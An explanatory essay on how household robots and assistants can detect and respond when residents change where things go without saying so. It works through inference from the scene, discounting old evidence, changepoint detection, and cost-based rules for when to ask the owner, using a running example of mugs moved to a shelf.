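# How household agents should act when owners change their arrangements without saying so

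## When a home changes and nobody tells the robot

A household agent is a robot that moves things in a home, or a software assistant that controls its devices. To be of much use, it has to learn household conventions, the unwritten rules about where things go and when things happen in a particular home, such as which shelf the rice goes on or when the heating comes on. People change these conventions fairly often and seldom think to tell a machine. Researchers in robotics and interactive learning treat this as a problem of nonstationary preferences, or preferences that change over time. Something an agent learned correctly in spring can be false by autumn, and deciding what the agent should do after an unannounced change is harder than it looks.

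A robot unloads the dishwasher every evening and puts the mugs in the cupboard, as its owner showed it in its first week. One morning it finds four mugs on the open shelf by the coffee machine, though nobody has said anything to it about mugs. There are at least five possible explanations, and they don't all call for the same response.

| What happened | The four mugs this morning | Clean mugs tomorrow | What the robot's memory should hold |
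|---|---|---|---|
| New convention: the household has decided that mugs belong by the machine | Leave them | Shelf | Shelf, in place of cupboard |
| Returning routine: a resident's bad shoulder is playing up again and the cupboard is too high | Leave them | Shelf, until the shoulder heals | Both places, and some sign of which one applies |
| One-off exception: guests are coming at eleven | Leave them until the guests have gone | Cupboard | Cupboard, as before |
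| Clutter: someone half-emptied the dishwasher and then took a phone call | Put them in the cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard, as before |
| Another resident's doing: one partner likes the shelf, and the one who taught the robot doesn't | Depends on who has a say | Depends on who has a say | Whose preference it is, as well as what it is |

The robot should leave the mugs where they are this morning if the household has a new convention, an old routine has come back, or guests are on the way. These cases require different actions only tomorrow, when there are clean mugs to put away. So the robot can act correctly today and still record the wrong reason in its memory, and nobody will notice until the next load of dishes. If it returns the mugs to the cupboard in any of these cases, it commits an unwanted reversal, which means undoing a change that a resident made on purpose. But if it assumes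 every stray mug was left out on purpose, it will never put any of them away.

Usually neither of the two places is more sensible than the other. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mug that one person keeps by the kettle and another keeps in a cabinet. They propose four reasons why people put an object where they do: it fits the space well, it is easy to reach when used often, it is near the things that go with it, or it is where most people would look. They had 63 participants arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate statements about their own reasons, and found the four reasons distinct enough to measure separately. A shelf by the coffee machine is easy to reach and near related things, while a cupboard is where most people would look. A robot that knows these reasons can explain either arrangement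 after the fact, but it still won't know which one the household wants.

Software assistants face the same problem. An assistant has learned to turn the heating on at half past six, and one morning a resident turns it off by hand. She may have started a late shift, taken a week's leave, or just felt warm.

### The formal problem

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. In each of T rounds, the user has a true preference state, M, which the agent cannot see. The agent keeps an explicit memory, M̂, as its running estimate of M. It receives an instruction, observes the scene, consults M̂ and chooses an action. The error is 1 if that action differs from the best action under M, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimize the total error over all T rounds.

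M can switch from one convention to another at any time. Liang and colleagues assume that preferences hold steady between switches and that at most K switches occur in the T rounds. Suppose the dishwasher runs every evening for a year, so that T is 365, and M and M̂ both read "mugs: cupboard" at first. After evening 100 the household moves its mugs, so M becomes "mugs: shelf" while M̂ stays the same. Although K is only 1, the robot puts the mugs in the wrong place on the remaining 265 evenings if nothing corrects it. The damage depends less on how often people change their minds than on how long the robot keeps the old entry.

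Liang and colleagues draw an important distinction between two ways M̂ can fail. They call the first known uncertainty. A newly delivered robot, for example, has no entry for where mugs go. It can detect that gap in its memory, so it has a clear reason to ask the owner before acting. They also call a round ambiguous when even the best possible guess, given everything the agent has seen so far, would be wrong with at least some fixed probability. Rounds tend to be ambiguous when the agent's memory is empty.

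A stale memory is a stored preference that was once right and is now wrong, but that the agent still holds with confidence. Liang and colleagues call such an agent "confidently wrong", and give the example of a memory that lists Coke as the favourite drink of someone who has switched to Sprite. An uncertainty gate, a rule that makes the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold, doesn't help here because the agent's confidence is high. In Liang and colleagues' simulations, agents stopped asking once their notes looked settled. Measuring confidence more carefully won't help either if the agent measures it only against its own old notes.

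The mug case is a little kinder than that. In Liang and colleagues' setting, news of a switch arrives mainly in words, after the agent has already brought the wrong drink. In the kitchen the mugs themselves are news. Four mugs on a shelf conflict with the entry in memory, and the conflict can turn a confident error into a doubt, provided the robot treats the position of the mugs as evidence about what people want and not merely as a mess to clear. (It won't always get the chance. If the owner settles on the shelf while every mug in the house is in the dishwasher, there is nothing to see.)

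Let p be the probability, given everything the robot has seen, that a resident put the mugs on the shelf on purpose and wants them there for now. It includes the probabilities of a new convention, a returning routine, a one-off exception and a deliberate move by another resident. The remaining probability, 1 − p, is that the mugs are clutter.

As an invented example, suppose that people in this home leave stray mugs on the shelf one morning in ten and deliberately move mugs there one morning in a hundred. Going by those rates alone, p is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, and the robot should probably tidy up. Now suppose the four mugs stand in a neat row. If stray mugs end up in a neat row one time in fifty, and mugs moved on purpose do so half the time, then p = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02), or about 71 percent, and the robot should now hesitate. Under a scoring rule that counts every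 error as 1, the robot does better to put the mugs back when p is below one half and to leave them when p is above it.

That scoring rule counts an unwanted reversal the same as a mug left on the wrong shelf, though many owners would mind one much more than the other. It also leaves questions out of the error total; Liang and colleagues separately measure how often an agent needs feedback. Their agent keeps separate notes for each user, which works better for a favourite drink than for a shelf that two people share.

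Returning routines also fit the formalism awkwardly. It can count one as two switches, out and back, so the agent has to learn the cupboard a second time. Or M can stay fixed and contain the whole rule, "cupboard, except when the shoulder is bad", with the state of the shoulder as context. Liang and colleagues allow for preferences of this kind (their fictional user Kate likes tea when she is sleepy) and note that an agent whose memory ignores the context will again be confidently wrong. It is partly a modelling choice whether to say that the home has changed or only the circumstances have, but that choice doesn't affect what the robot can see of the circumstances.

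### What earlier tidying robots assumed

For most of the past decade, researchers worked on a different problem, which is that people differ from one another. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, borrowed the method that shops and film services use to make recommendations. They built a table with a row for every pair of objects and a column for every person. Each cell holds a rating from 0 to 1 for how much that person wants the two objects in the same container. Crowdsourced surveys supplied 37,597 ratings of grocery pairs from 1,284 people, which left about 84 percent of the cells empty. The model fills these in by predicting the rating for pair i and person j as μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ·tⱼ. The term μ is the overall average rating, bᵢ corrects for the pair (salt and pepper go together for nearly everyone), bⱼ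 corrects for a person who rates everything high or low, and sᵢ·tⱼ measures how well that person's taste matches that pair.

Abdo and colleagues thought it impractical for the robot to ask constantly, so it learns about someone new by looking at the shelves or asking about a few well-chosen pairs of objects. In each of 25 trials, a real robot looked at 15 objects arranged in one survey participant's style and then had to put away two more. It predicted the right shelf for 82 percent of the objects it had to put away.

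The table has one undated cell for each person and pair of objects. The robot can add new observations, which Abdo and colleagues present as lifelong learning, but the model cannot represent a rating that held until March and then stopped holding. It also treats whatever arrangement it finds on the shelves as a preference, rating a pair 1 if the objects share a shelf and 0 if they don't. When the researchers moved the coffee from beside the tea to beside the flour, the predicted places of cake mix and sugar changed too. In the terms used above, the robot sets p to 1 whenever it looks. Between looks it relies on the old ratings, which amounts to setting p to 0. Depending on the timing, it can record a misplaced mug as a preference or miss a real preference.

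*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) reduces the data a robot needs from each person. A large language model turns a handful of examples of where someone puts things into general rules, which the robot then applies to objects it hasn't met. This gave the right place for 91.2 percent of unseen objects in the benchmark, and the mobile robot successfully put away 85.0 percent of objects in real rooms. The rules carried over well to new objects, but a rule drawn once from a few examples may no longer hold a month later. Liang and colleagues criticize most earlier work on personal assistants for relying on static data. Even the planner that Fashae and colleagues published in March 2026, which takes people's reasons into account, describes each person by four weights with no term for a change of mind.

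Memory has changed the most since then. Liang and colleagues' agent stores preferences as short notes in ordinary language, and when a new remark is close enough to an existing note, a language model rewrites that note. "Mugs: cupboard" can become "mugs: shelf" in one step, with no retraining. They also test agents on simulated people whose preferences change partway through. Robots have also begun to remember rooms. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid explored a kitchen new to it and built a lasting model of the space. When asked for some forgotten medicine, it used stored images to find the right drawer and fetched the medicine. A memory of where things are is easier to check than a memory of where people want them, but both can become outdated.

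At the end of 2026 a person still makes many of these decisions. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sells apartment cleanings by humanoids that human operators steer remotely, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The company has completed a couple hundred cleanings, and its cofounder says the robot can vacuum and mop without human help. 1X's humanoid NEO, on sale for about 20,000 dollars, also works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Tau's sales pitch goes further, promising that after a few weekly visits the robot will remember where a household's things go and put them back there, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位 in *天线宝宝”机器人上门做保洁，200元/小时，纯·人工·智能* (2026). If the household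 has since moved its mugs out of the cupboard, a robot that relies on this memory will put them back in it.

### Four possible responses

An agent can handle the mugs in four ways. It can infer, estimating p from what it sees and going with the more likely reading. It can ask a resident before it touches anything (a pre-action question). It can leave the mugs where they are and get on with the rest of the dishes (abstention). Or it can act on its best guess and, if that turns out to be wrong, learn from what a resident says or does afterward (post-action correction).

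When an agent is unsure, the usual cautious defaults are to ask or to leave things alone. An agent can also combine the four approaches. Liang and colleagues' agent, for example, asks when its memory has nothing on the subject, and otherwise acts and waits to hear whether it was wrong.

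## The case for inferring the new arrangement from what the robot sees

Of the four responses, inference requires the least effort from the owner. Someone who moves the mugs to the shelf has already decided where they belong and left them in plain view, so explaining the change to a robot is an extra chore. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) cites studies of domestic work that describe the ideal helper as someone who identifies needs and acts without being asked. It also cites user research in which people preferred robots that learn their habits by observation to robots that need constant instruction. A human housekeeper who found the mugs lined up by the coffee machine would probably put the next clean one beside them without calling the owner at work to ask.

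Owners also can't announce a change they haven't noticed making. An owner might start leaving a mug by the coffee machine because it saves a few steps, and within a month the cupboard holds only the spares. If asked where the mugs go, she may well still say the cupboard. In that case, where she leaves them each morning is better evidence than her answer.

### A home as evidence of what people want

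Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. The method relies on the fact that people have usually lived in a place for some time before a robot arrives, so they have already made it closer to how they like it. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been taking care to walk around it.

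Suppose the robot arrives to find the room in state s₀, and needs to know what the resident, Alice, cares about. Shah and colleagues describe a state by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and Alice's wishes by a list of weights θ, so that the reward of a state is θ·f(s). The robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely. That likelihood is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀, a₀ | θ)

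where the sum runs over every sequence of states (s) and actions (a) by which Alice could have arrived at s₀ in T steps. To get the probability of each sequence, the robot needs a model of Alice. Shah and colleagues assume that she chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect if she takes it. She almost always picks the best action when a lot depends on it, and acts nearly at random when little does.

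The robot then guesses θ and considers the histories that could have ended in s₀. For each history, it computes how θ would have to change to make that history more likely. It averages these changes, giving more weight to more likely histories, then adjusts θ and repeats the process with the new θ.

Suppose Alice crosses a room ten times, choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about vases, she is equally likely to take either route each time, and the vase has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all ten crossings. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares about vases, and the evidence gets stronger the longer she has lived there. The robot learns almost nothing about whether she cares about carpets, because they look the same whether or not she walks on them.

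Shah and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds. In most of them the robot also had an incomplete instruction, and it acted on a weighted sum of that instruction and what it had inferred about Alice. They compared it with a robot that followed the instruction literally and two cautious robots, one that tried to keep every feature of the room as it found it and one that avoided anything that would make states of the world harder to reach.

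The vase room was the easy case. The robots were told to go to the purple door. The literal robot walked straight through the vase, while the inferring robot and both cautious ones went around it.

Another room also had a toy train running along a track. The robot that tried to keep everything as it was broke the train immediately, because a broken train doesn't move. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left the train alone, because it had worked out that she didn't want it broken and didn't mind where on the track it was. That distinction would be useful in a real home, where many things move and nobody cares where they end up.

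In the apple world, the robot had no useful instruction. It saw two apples in a basket, knew the basket had been empty when Alice started, and concluded that she wanted apples there. It then picked more, which neither cautious robot did. Of the five worlds, this one is most like the mugs example, because the robot takes over a job after seeing only its results.

A further test used a train that stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery. One of Alice's two batteries was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to keep running and put in the other battery, even when its instruction mentioned only the purple door. The cautious robots treated using up a battery as a side effect, a change their task did not call for, so under that instruction they let the train stop. The inferring robot also wrongly concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting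 a running train and wanting fewer batteries fit the evidence almost equally well.

Inference failed in the room with the far-away vase. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The inferring robot walked through it on the way to its goal, while both cautious robots avoided it. When the researchers didn't tell the inferring robot where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided the vase. A robot can learn from inference only about things that residents have had occasion to disturb.

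These worlds were all small enough for the robot to consider every possible history, and it knew exactly how they worked and which features to look at. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these assumptions. Its program learns to work backward from a state, inferring the action that led there and the state before it. It then simulates forward from the inferred starting point, using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts that estimate until the backward and forward runs agree. From a single snapshot of a simulated running robot balanced on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well. For plain running, though, a crude rule that rewarded any resemblance to the snapshot often did as well or better, and good backward models proved hard to train. Neither group tried the method in a real home.

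### Keeping up with change

Shah and colleagues' robot looks at the room once, when it arrives, but a robot that stays for years has to weigh this week's evidence against last spring's. It can give older evidence less weight over time, or it can try to detect when the arrangement changed.

Robots that allow for changing tastes have existed for at least a decade. In *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, Baraka and Veloso (2015) modelled users who get bored or like surprises, and had a service robot learn from users' ratings which light animations to show them.

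The usual way to fade old observations is to discount them. *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (Kim et al., 2024) multiplies the weight of every past observation by a number γ between 0 and 1 whenever a new one arrives. An observation that is k rounds old then has weight γᵏ, and the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, that limit is 10, so the robot has a memory of about ten observations.

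Suppose the robot has seen the mugs in the cupboard every morning for months, and the household then moves them to the shelf for good. With γ at 0.9, the shelf has 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the total weight after n mornings, and it overtakes the cupboard on the seventh morning. With γ at 0.99 that takes 69 mornings, and with γ at 0.7 it takes two. A robot that never discounts has to see the mugs on the shelf on more mornings than it saw them in the cupboard.

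Kim and colleagues' robot shows a person two motions at a time, asks which is better, and fits its estimate of the person's preferences to the discounted answers. The same weighting would also work on sightings of mugs. In simulation, the method adapted faster than methods that count all answers equally, both when preferences drifted gradually and when they jumped twice during a driving task. It also did well when preferences stayed fixed. The researchers then had nine men in their twenties and thirties judge a real robot arm carrying an object over a laptop, and put a wine glass in the scene halfway through. Participants rated the arm's final motion closer to what they wanted than the motion from the best older method. The sample is small for a claim about households, but the result supports the approach.

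Their guarantee on the robot's estimate applies only once preferences have stayed the same for N(γ) = ln(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ) rounds. For γ = 0.9 that is about 23 rounds, after which evidence from before the switch carries 9 percent of the weight. A robot with an effective memory of ten observations can therefore still give considerable weight to the old convention after ten mornings.

A blunter alternative is a sliding window, which keeps the last τ observations at full weight and discards the rest. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied both methods in the setting of a gambler choosing among slot machines whose payouts suddenly change, and proved that both come close to the best possible performance. They also proved that if a method's losses grow only with the logarithm of time T when nothing changes, its losses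 must grow at least about as fast as T/log T once payouts can change, which is nearly as bad as not learning at all. So we can't tune a robot perfectly for a home that never changes and expect it to cope when the owners change their arrangements.

A switch detector gives old observations full weight until newer ones suggest that the arrangement has changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that a robot can use to track the run length, the number of observations since the last switch. At every step the run length either grows by one or resets to zero. The hazard is the probability of a reset, given how long the run has lasted. If a switch is equally likely at every step and switches come every λ steps on average, the hazard is always 1/λ. The robot keeps a probability for every possible run length and raises the probabilities of those whose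 past observations best predict today's.

### The mugs by Bayes' rule

Let p now stand for the probability that the household has moved its mugs to the shelf for good. (This is narrower than the earlier question of whether somebody put them there on purpose.) Before it sees anything, the robot sets p at 0.1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that mugs stand on the shelf on 90 percent of mornings if the change is lasting and on 20 percent if it isn't. After one sighting,

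p = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33

Each further sighting multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so p rises to 0.69 after two sightings and 0.91 after three. A robot that acts on the more likely reading clears the shelf on the first morning and starts using it on the second. If the shelf is empty on the fourth morning, p drops to 0.56.

Most of the disagreement between two sensible robots would come from the prior, the value of p before the first sighting.

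| Prior | One sighting | Two sightings | Three sightings | Four sightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

After the same three mornings, a robot that started at 0.01 is still putting the mugs away, while one that started at 0.3 is almost certain they belong on the shelf. A hazard works like a prior that the robot applies again each morning. If the robot expects a switch about once in 100 mornings, p rises to roughly 0.04, 0.20 and 0.54 over three successive sightings. This is slightly faster than in the top row because the household could change the arrangement on any morning.

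Somebody has to choose these numbers. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ simply as a sensitivity setting, with smaller values making the detector quicker to report a switch. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019) warns that a badly chosen hazard makes predictions worse when the data change. A robot could try to learn the hazard from the household, but it would have very little data if the family rearranges its mugs only once a year.

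### How well current systems read a home

In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) built a benchmark called PARSEC for robots that use both a person's past arrangements and the present scene. They had 72 people each arrange six sets of household objects online in one of 15 settings, such as a particular fridge, pantry or display shelf. The robot gets five of a person's arrangements and a partly filled version of the sixth, and has to put the remaining objects where that person put them.

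Using past arrangements and the present scene together helps a robot put objects in the right place. The researchers' own system, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to write rules for each past arrangement and merge them into one record. The record can list several acceptable places for the same object. The model then places the new objects alongside what is already there, and it put 59 percent of them in the right place. APRICOT, another language-model system that uses both kinds of evidence, placed 53 percent correctly in a version that asked no questions. TidyBot, which used a single past arrangement, placed 44 percent correctly. ConSOR, which uses only the present scene, placed 31 percent correctly in kinds of setting it hadn't trained on, and Abdo and colleagues' collaborative filtering placed 28 percent correctly.

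The researchers also asked 108 online raters to judge four of the systems. In settings with several types of surface, raters called ContextSortLM's arrangement a perfect match for the person's preferences in 61 percent of responses. With identical shelves, the figure was about 40 percent, and APRICOT did slightly better. Raters accepted most small differences in placement, so the 59 percent figure may understate how acceptable the results are.

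ContextSortLM is still wrong about four objects in ten. It ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well do better. But Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, reached the same 59 percent accuracy with a small model that learns from one person's five arrangements and uses no language model. Handing the uncertain objects to a language model raised accuracy only to 61 percent. Part of the limit may come from the evidence, because people aren't consistent. One participant put the peanut butter on different shelves in different arrangements.

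PARSEC has a bigger gap on unannounced changes. The researchers made each scene by removing objects from the correct answer, so the robot never has to deal with a present scene that contradicts the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that ContextSortLM relies too heavily on its record of the past when the present scene is crowded, which is when the scene provides the most information. They add that a coffee mug somebody once left in the fridge can distort the record.

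Collin and Ayub tested the effect of errors in the present scene, using synthetic homes. With two of ten visible objects in the wrong place, ContextSortLM's share of correct decisions fell from 24.3 to 22.9 percent, and their own system's fell from 35.9 to 35.4 percent. This stability is useful if the two objects are clutter, but if they are the first signs of a new convention, a robot that hardly reacts to them is slow to learn it.

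Patel and Chernova test a setting closer to daily life. Their robot, GAP, watches a simulated resident over several weeks and gives recent days more weight. Every five days it adjusts how quickly older days lose weight, choosing the rate that best explains the newest observations. A language model decided whether the resident accepted each of the robot's moves, undid it or put the object somewhere better. On balance, GAP saved the resident 17.7 percent of the actions she would otherwise have taken, compared with 44.4 percent for a robot that knew the future. It also disrupted 11.7 percent of her actions by leaving an object in the wrong place.

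Two earlier systems that had scored well on recorded data did far worse once the resident could respond. One of them, STREAK, was designed for households that change over time, but it was learning partly from a home it had already rearranged. It caused about 1.6 extra actions for every action the resident would have taken without it.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, assume that preferences do not change while the agent is in use, and revise the agent's rules only to fix misunderstandings.

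### Exceptions that look like rules, and homes caught mid-change

Suppose guests stay for five days and the household keeps mugs on the shelf during the visit. A robot with γ at 0.7 adopts the shelf on the second morning and keeps using it after the guests leave, until it has seen mugs in the cupboard on two mornings. A robot with γ at 0.9 keeps using the cupboard throughout the visit, but it needs a week to accept a real change. No discount gets both cases right, because a five-day visit and a lasting change look the same for the first five mornings. Forgetting also discards information the robot will need if a routine returns. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) found that simulated robots did better during a second illness if they had kept their raw sightings from the first.

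Switch detection has the same problem. The calculation that gave 0.91 treats each morning as independent, but exceptions caused by guests tend to cluster. Suppose mugs still appear on the shelf on 20 percent of ordinary mornings, but the probability rises to 80 percent if they appeared the morning before. Three sightings in a row without any lasting change then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128, compared with 0.008 in the simpler model. With the prior still at 0.1, p falls from 0.91 to 0.39. The robot also has to count only new evidence, so four mugs left untouched from Tuesday to Friday count as one sighting.

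The idea behind Shah and colleagues' method is least reliable just after a switch, because residents have shaped a home to their wishes only if they have had the time and energy. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. Nobody could tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be. Similarly, a kitchen halfway through a reorganization, with four mugs on the shelf and eight still in the cupboard, matches neither the old convention nor the new one.

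The robot's interpretation of those twelve mugs depends on T, the length of time it assumes people have been arranging the room. Shah and colleagues varied T in their experiments. When the robot in the apple world assumed far too long a history, it inferred that Alice couldn't care much about apples, since she had picked only two in all that time. Similarly, a robot that assumes people have been arranging the kitchen for months will conclude that the household doesn't much want mugs on the shelf, or all twelve would be there by now. The robot does better if it sets T to the run length, the time since the last switch, and assumes that nobody has moved the eight mugs in the cupboard yet.

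But a short history fits many different wishes. When Shah and colleagues' robot assumed that Alice had taken only one or two actions, it was quite unsure what she wanted. A robot is right to be that unsure on the first morning after a switch, but it still has to decide where to put the clean mugs from the dishwasher.

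## The case for asking the owner

On that first morning, the owner could answer the question in a few words. She knows whether she put the mugs on the shelf on purpose, and she can probably say whether the reason is guests, a bad shoulder or a new idea about the kitchen. A robot that relies on inference needs several more mornings to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, and by then it may have cleared the shelf more than once.

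An unnecessary question is also less trouble for the owner than a wrong move. If the robot asks about mugs that turn out to be clutter, she loses a few seconds. If it puts away mugs that she set out deliberately, she has to fetch them again, and she may start to wonder what else it has moved.

Asking also leaves the decision with the owner, whereas a robot that infers the new arrangement decides for itself what her behaviour meant. If four mugs are on the shelf and eight are still in the cupboard, she may not have a settled preference to infer, and a question gives her the chance to form one.

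The owner's answers won't always be right, because she may not have noticed a change in her own habits. But "did you mean to leave these four mugs here?" is much easier to answer accurately than "where do mugs go?"

### When a question is worth its cost

The standard rule for when to ask comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it opened her calendar, asked whether she wanted help, or did nothing.

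Let A be an action and G the event that the user wants it. The expected utility of acting is

eu(A) = P(G) · u(A, G) + (1 − P(G)) · u(A, not G)

and the expected utility of doing nothing has the same form, with "not A" in place of A. Plotted against P(G), these are two straight lines, and the program should act once P(G) is to the right of the point where they cross. Asking adds a third line. If the user doesn't want the action, a question usually does less harm than acting. If she does want it, a question is usually worse than just getting on with it. This gives two thresholds: do nothing below the lower one, act above the upper one, and ask in between.

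For the mugs, it is simpler to compare how much each action inconveniences the owner. Let p again be the probability that the mugs are on the shelf on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that an unwanted reversal causes 10 units of inconvenience, leaving real clutter causes 2, and a question causes 0.5, and that the owner always answers correctly. Then the expected inconvenience is 10p for returning the mugs to the cupboard, 2(1 − p) for leaving them, and 0.5 for asking, whatever p is.

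| p | Return the mugs | Leave them | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.50 | Return |
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.71 | 7.10 | 0.58 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Leave |

Returning the mugs has a lower expected loss than asking when 10p is less than 0.5, so when p is below 0.05. Leaving them has a lower expected loss than asking when 2(1 − p) is less than 0.5, so when p is above 0.75. The robot should ask when p is between 0.05 and 0.75. That range is wide enough to include both of the earlier invented cases, the stray mugs at 9 percent and the neat row at 71 percent. If the robot counted all errors equally, it would have returned the mugs in the first case and left them in the second, without asking in either.

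Now suppose the penalty for asking a question rises. A robot that can't ask faces the highest expected penalty when its two other options are equally bad, at 10p = 2(1 − p), or p = 1/6. That penalty is about 1.67, so a question with a larger penalty is never the best choice, however unsure the robot is. In general, if the penalties are R for a reversal, C for clutter and q for a question, the robot should ask when p lies between q/R and 1 − q/C. That range disappears once q reaches RC/(R + C).

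So a lot depends on when the robot asks. The same question might carry a penalty of 0.5 while the owner is making coffee and 3 if it reaches her in a meeting. Horvitz similarly argued that an unwanted action is worse when it interrupts someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. He also measured how long people spent reading a message before they wanted help with their calendars, so that LookOut could wait that long before offering it. A robot can likewise leave the mugs for now and ask at dinner.

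The owner may also not reply. LookOut asked its question and waited for a time that depended on how likely it thought the user was to want help. If no reply came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If half of the robot's questions get no answer, every question still carries a penalty of 0.5, and half the time the robot still has to choose between returning and leaving. It should now ask only when p is between 0.10 and 0.50, a narrower range than before.

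However, these sums cover only one morning. If the household has moved its mugs for good, one answer can correct the robot's memory and prevent a mistake every evening afterwards. Over the next year, that may make the question well worth asking even if four mugs alone would not justify it, provided the robot asks where the mugs should go from now on.

### How a robot can tell that it is unsure

The cost rule needs a value for p, but the models many robots now rely on tend to be overconfident. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, try to correct for this. Their robot arm generates ten candidate movements and uses a learned simulator to predict how each would turn out. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes these outcomes in words. It then answers a multiple-choice question about which outcome fits the user's instruction, with "none of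 the above" as an option.

To find out how far to trust the answers, the researchers used conformal prediction, a method that sets a cut-off from practice cases. They collected 80 cases, half of them with ambiguous instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", and labelled every correct option. For each case, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave any correct option at any stage of the task. They wanted the cut-off to include all the correct options at least 85 percent of the time. With 80 cases, that meant setting it at the 69th highest of the recorded probabilities.

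Suppose the cut-off is 0.3. If the model gives one outcome a probability of 0.9, only that outcome passes and the robot acts. If it gives two outcomes 0.55 and 0.40, both pass and the robot asks which one the user wants. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the demonstration.

An overconfident model can meet the 85 percent target only with a very low cut-off, which makes the robot ask about nearly everything. Yuan and colleagues therefore split the model's judgement into two parts. When the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", the model first lists the possible meanings (left-handed or right-handed) and gives each a probability. It then judges the outcomes under each meaning separately, and the program combines the results. Without this split, if all ten candidate movements put the block in the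 right-hand hole, the model strongly favours that hole and does not account for the possibility that the user is left-handed.

Yuan and colleagues report that this combination reached the 85 percent target with fewer questions than the alternatives. Having the model reason step by step instead often made it see ambiguity everywhere, and it asked for clarification in nearly every case. In a task that involved putting a cup in one of two bins, an earlier system without calibration improved on the arm's basic success rate by 45 percent when instructions were clear but by only 15 percent when they were ambiguous. Calibration and questions added a further 15 percent in the ambiguous cases. People had to step in for about 6 percent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and intervened at will. (The researchers counted each question as one step.)

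This is good evidence that a robot can learn to ask about an ambiguous instruction, but weaker evidence about how it will handle a household that has changed its mind. The 85 percent guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the practice cases, and after a switch they don't. If the practice cases date from when mugs belonged in the cupboard, the robot can be well calibrated for that arrangement but not for the current one. The 85 percent target also treats all errors alike, whereas under the cost rule the robot asks more readily when the likely mistake is a reversal.

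### Choosing what to ask

A robot that decides to ask still has to choose a question. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their belongings while they handle them. The user wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot. When she picks up a cup, the system looks up household jobs the robot might later do with it, such as fetching it for a drink or putting it away. A language model then lists personal facts that could affect those jobs. For each fact, the model has to give two possible answers and explain how each would change what the robot does. It drops any fact that makes no difference.

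The system next removes facts that its memory already covers. It rates each remaining fact 0, 1 or 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and for usefulness to the robot's future help, then multiplies the two ratings. If the user is drinking from a cup, what she usually drinks from it scores 2 × 2 = 4, while a fact unrelated to what she is doing scores 0, however useful it might be later. The system asks about the fact with the highest score, but waits if every score is zero, if it can't tell what the user is doing, or if she hasn't answered the last question. The scores are based on a language model's rough ratings, and Hu and colleagues don't present them as expected costs.

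EgoAsk instructs the language model to preserve words such as "only", "not" and "today" in the owner's answers. If the owner says of the mugs, "They're on the shelf today", that describes an exception, and a robot that stores it as "mugs: shelf" will be wrong once the guests leave. Hu and colleagues also recommend that a system check whether an unclear answer describes one occasion or a lasting habit.

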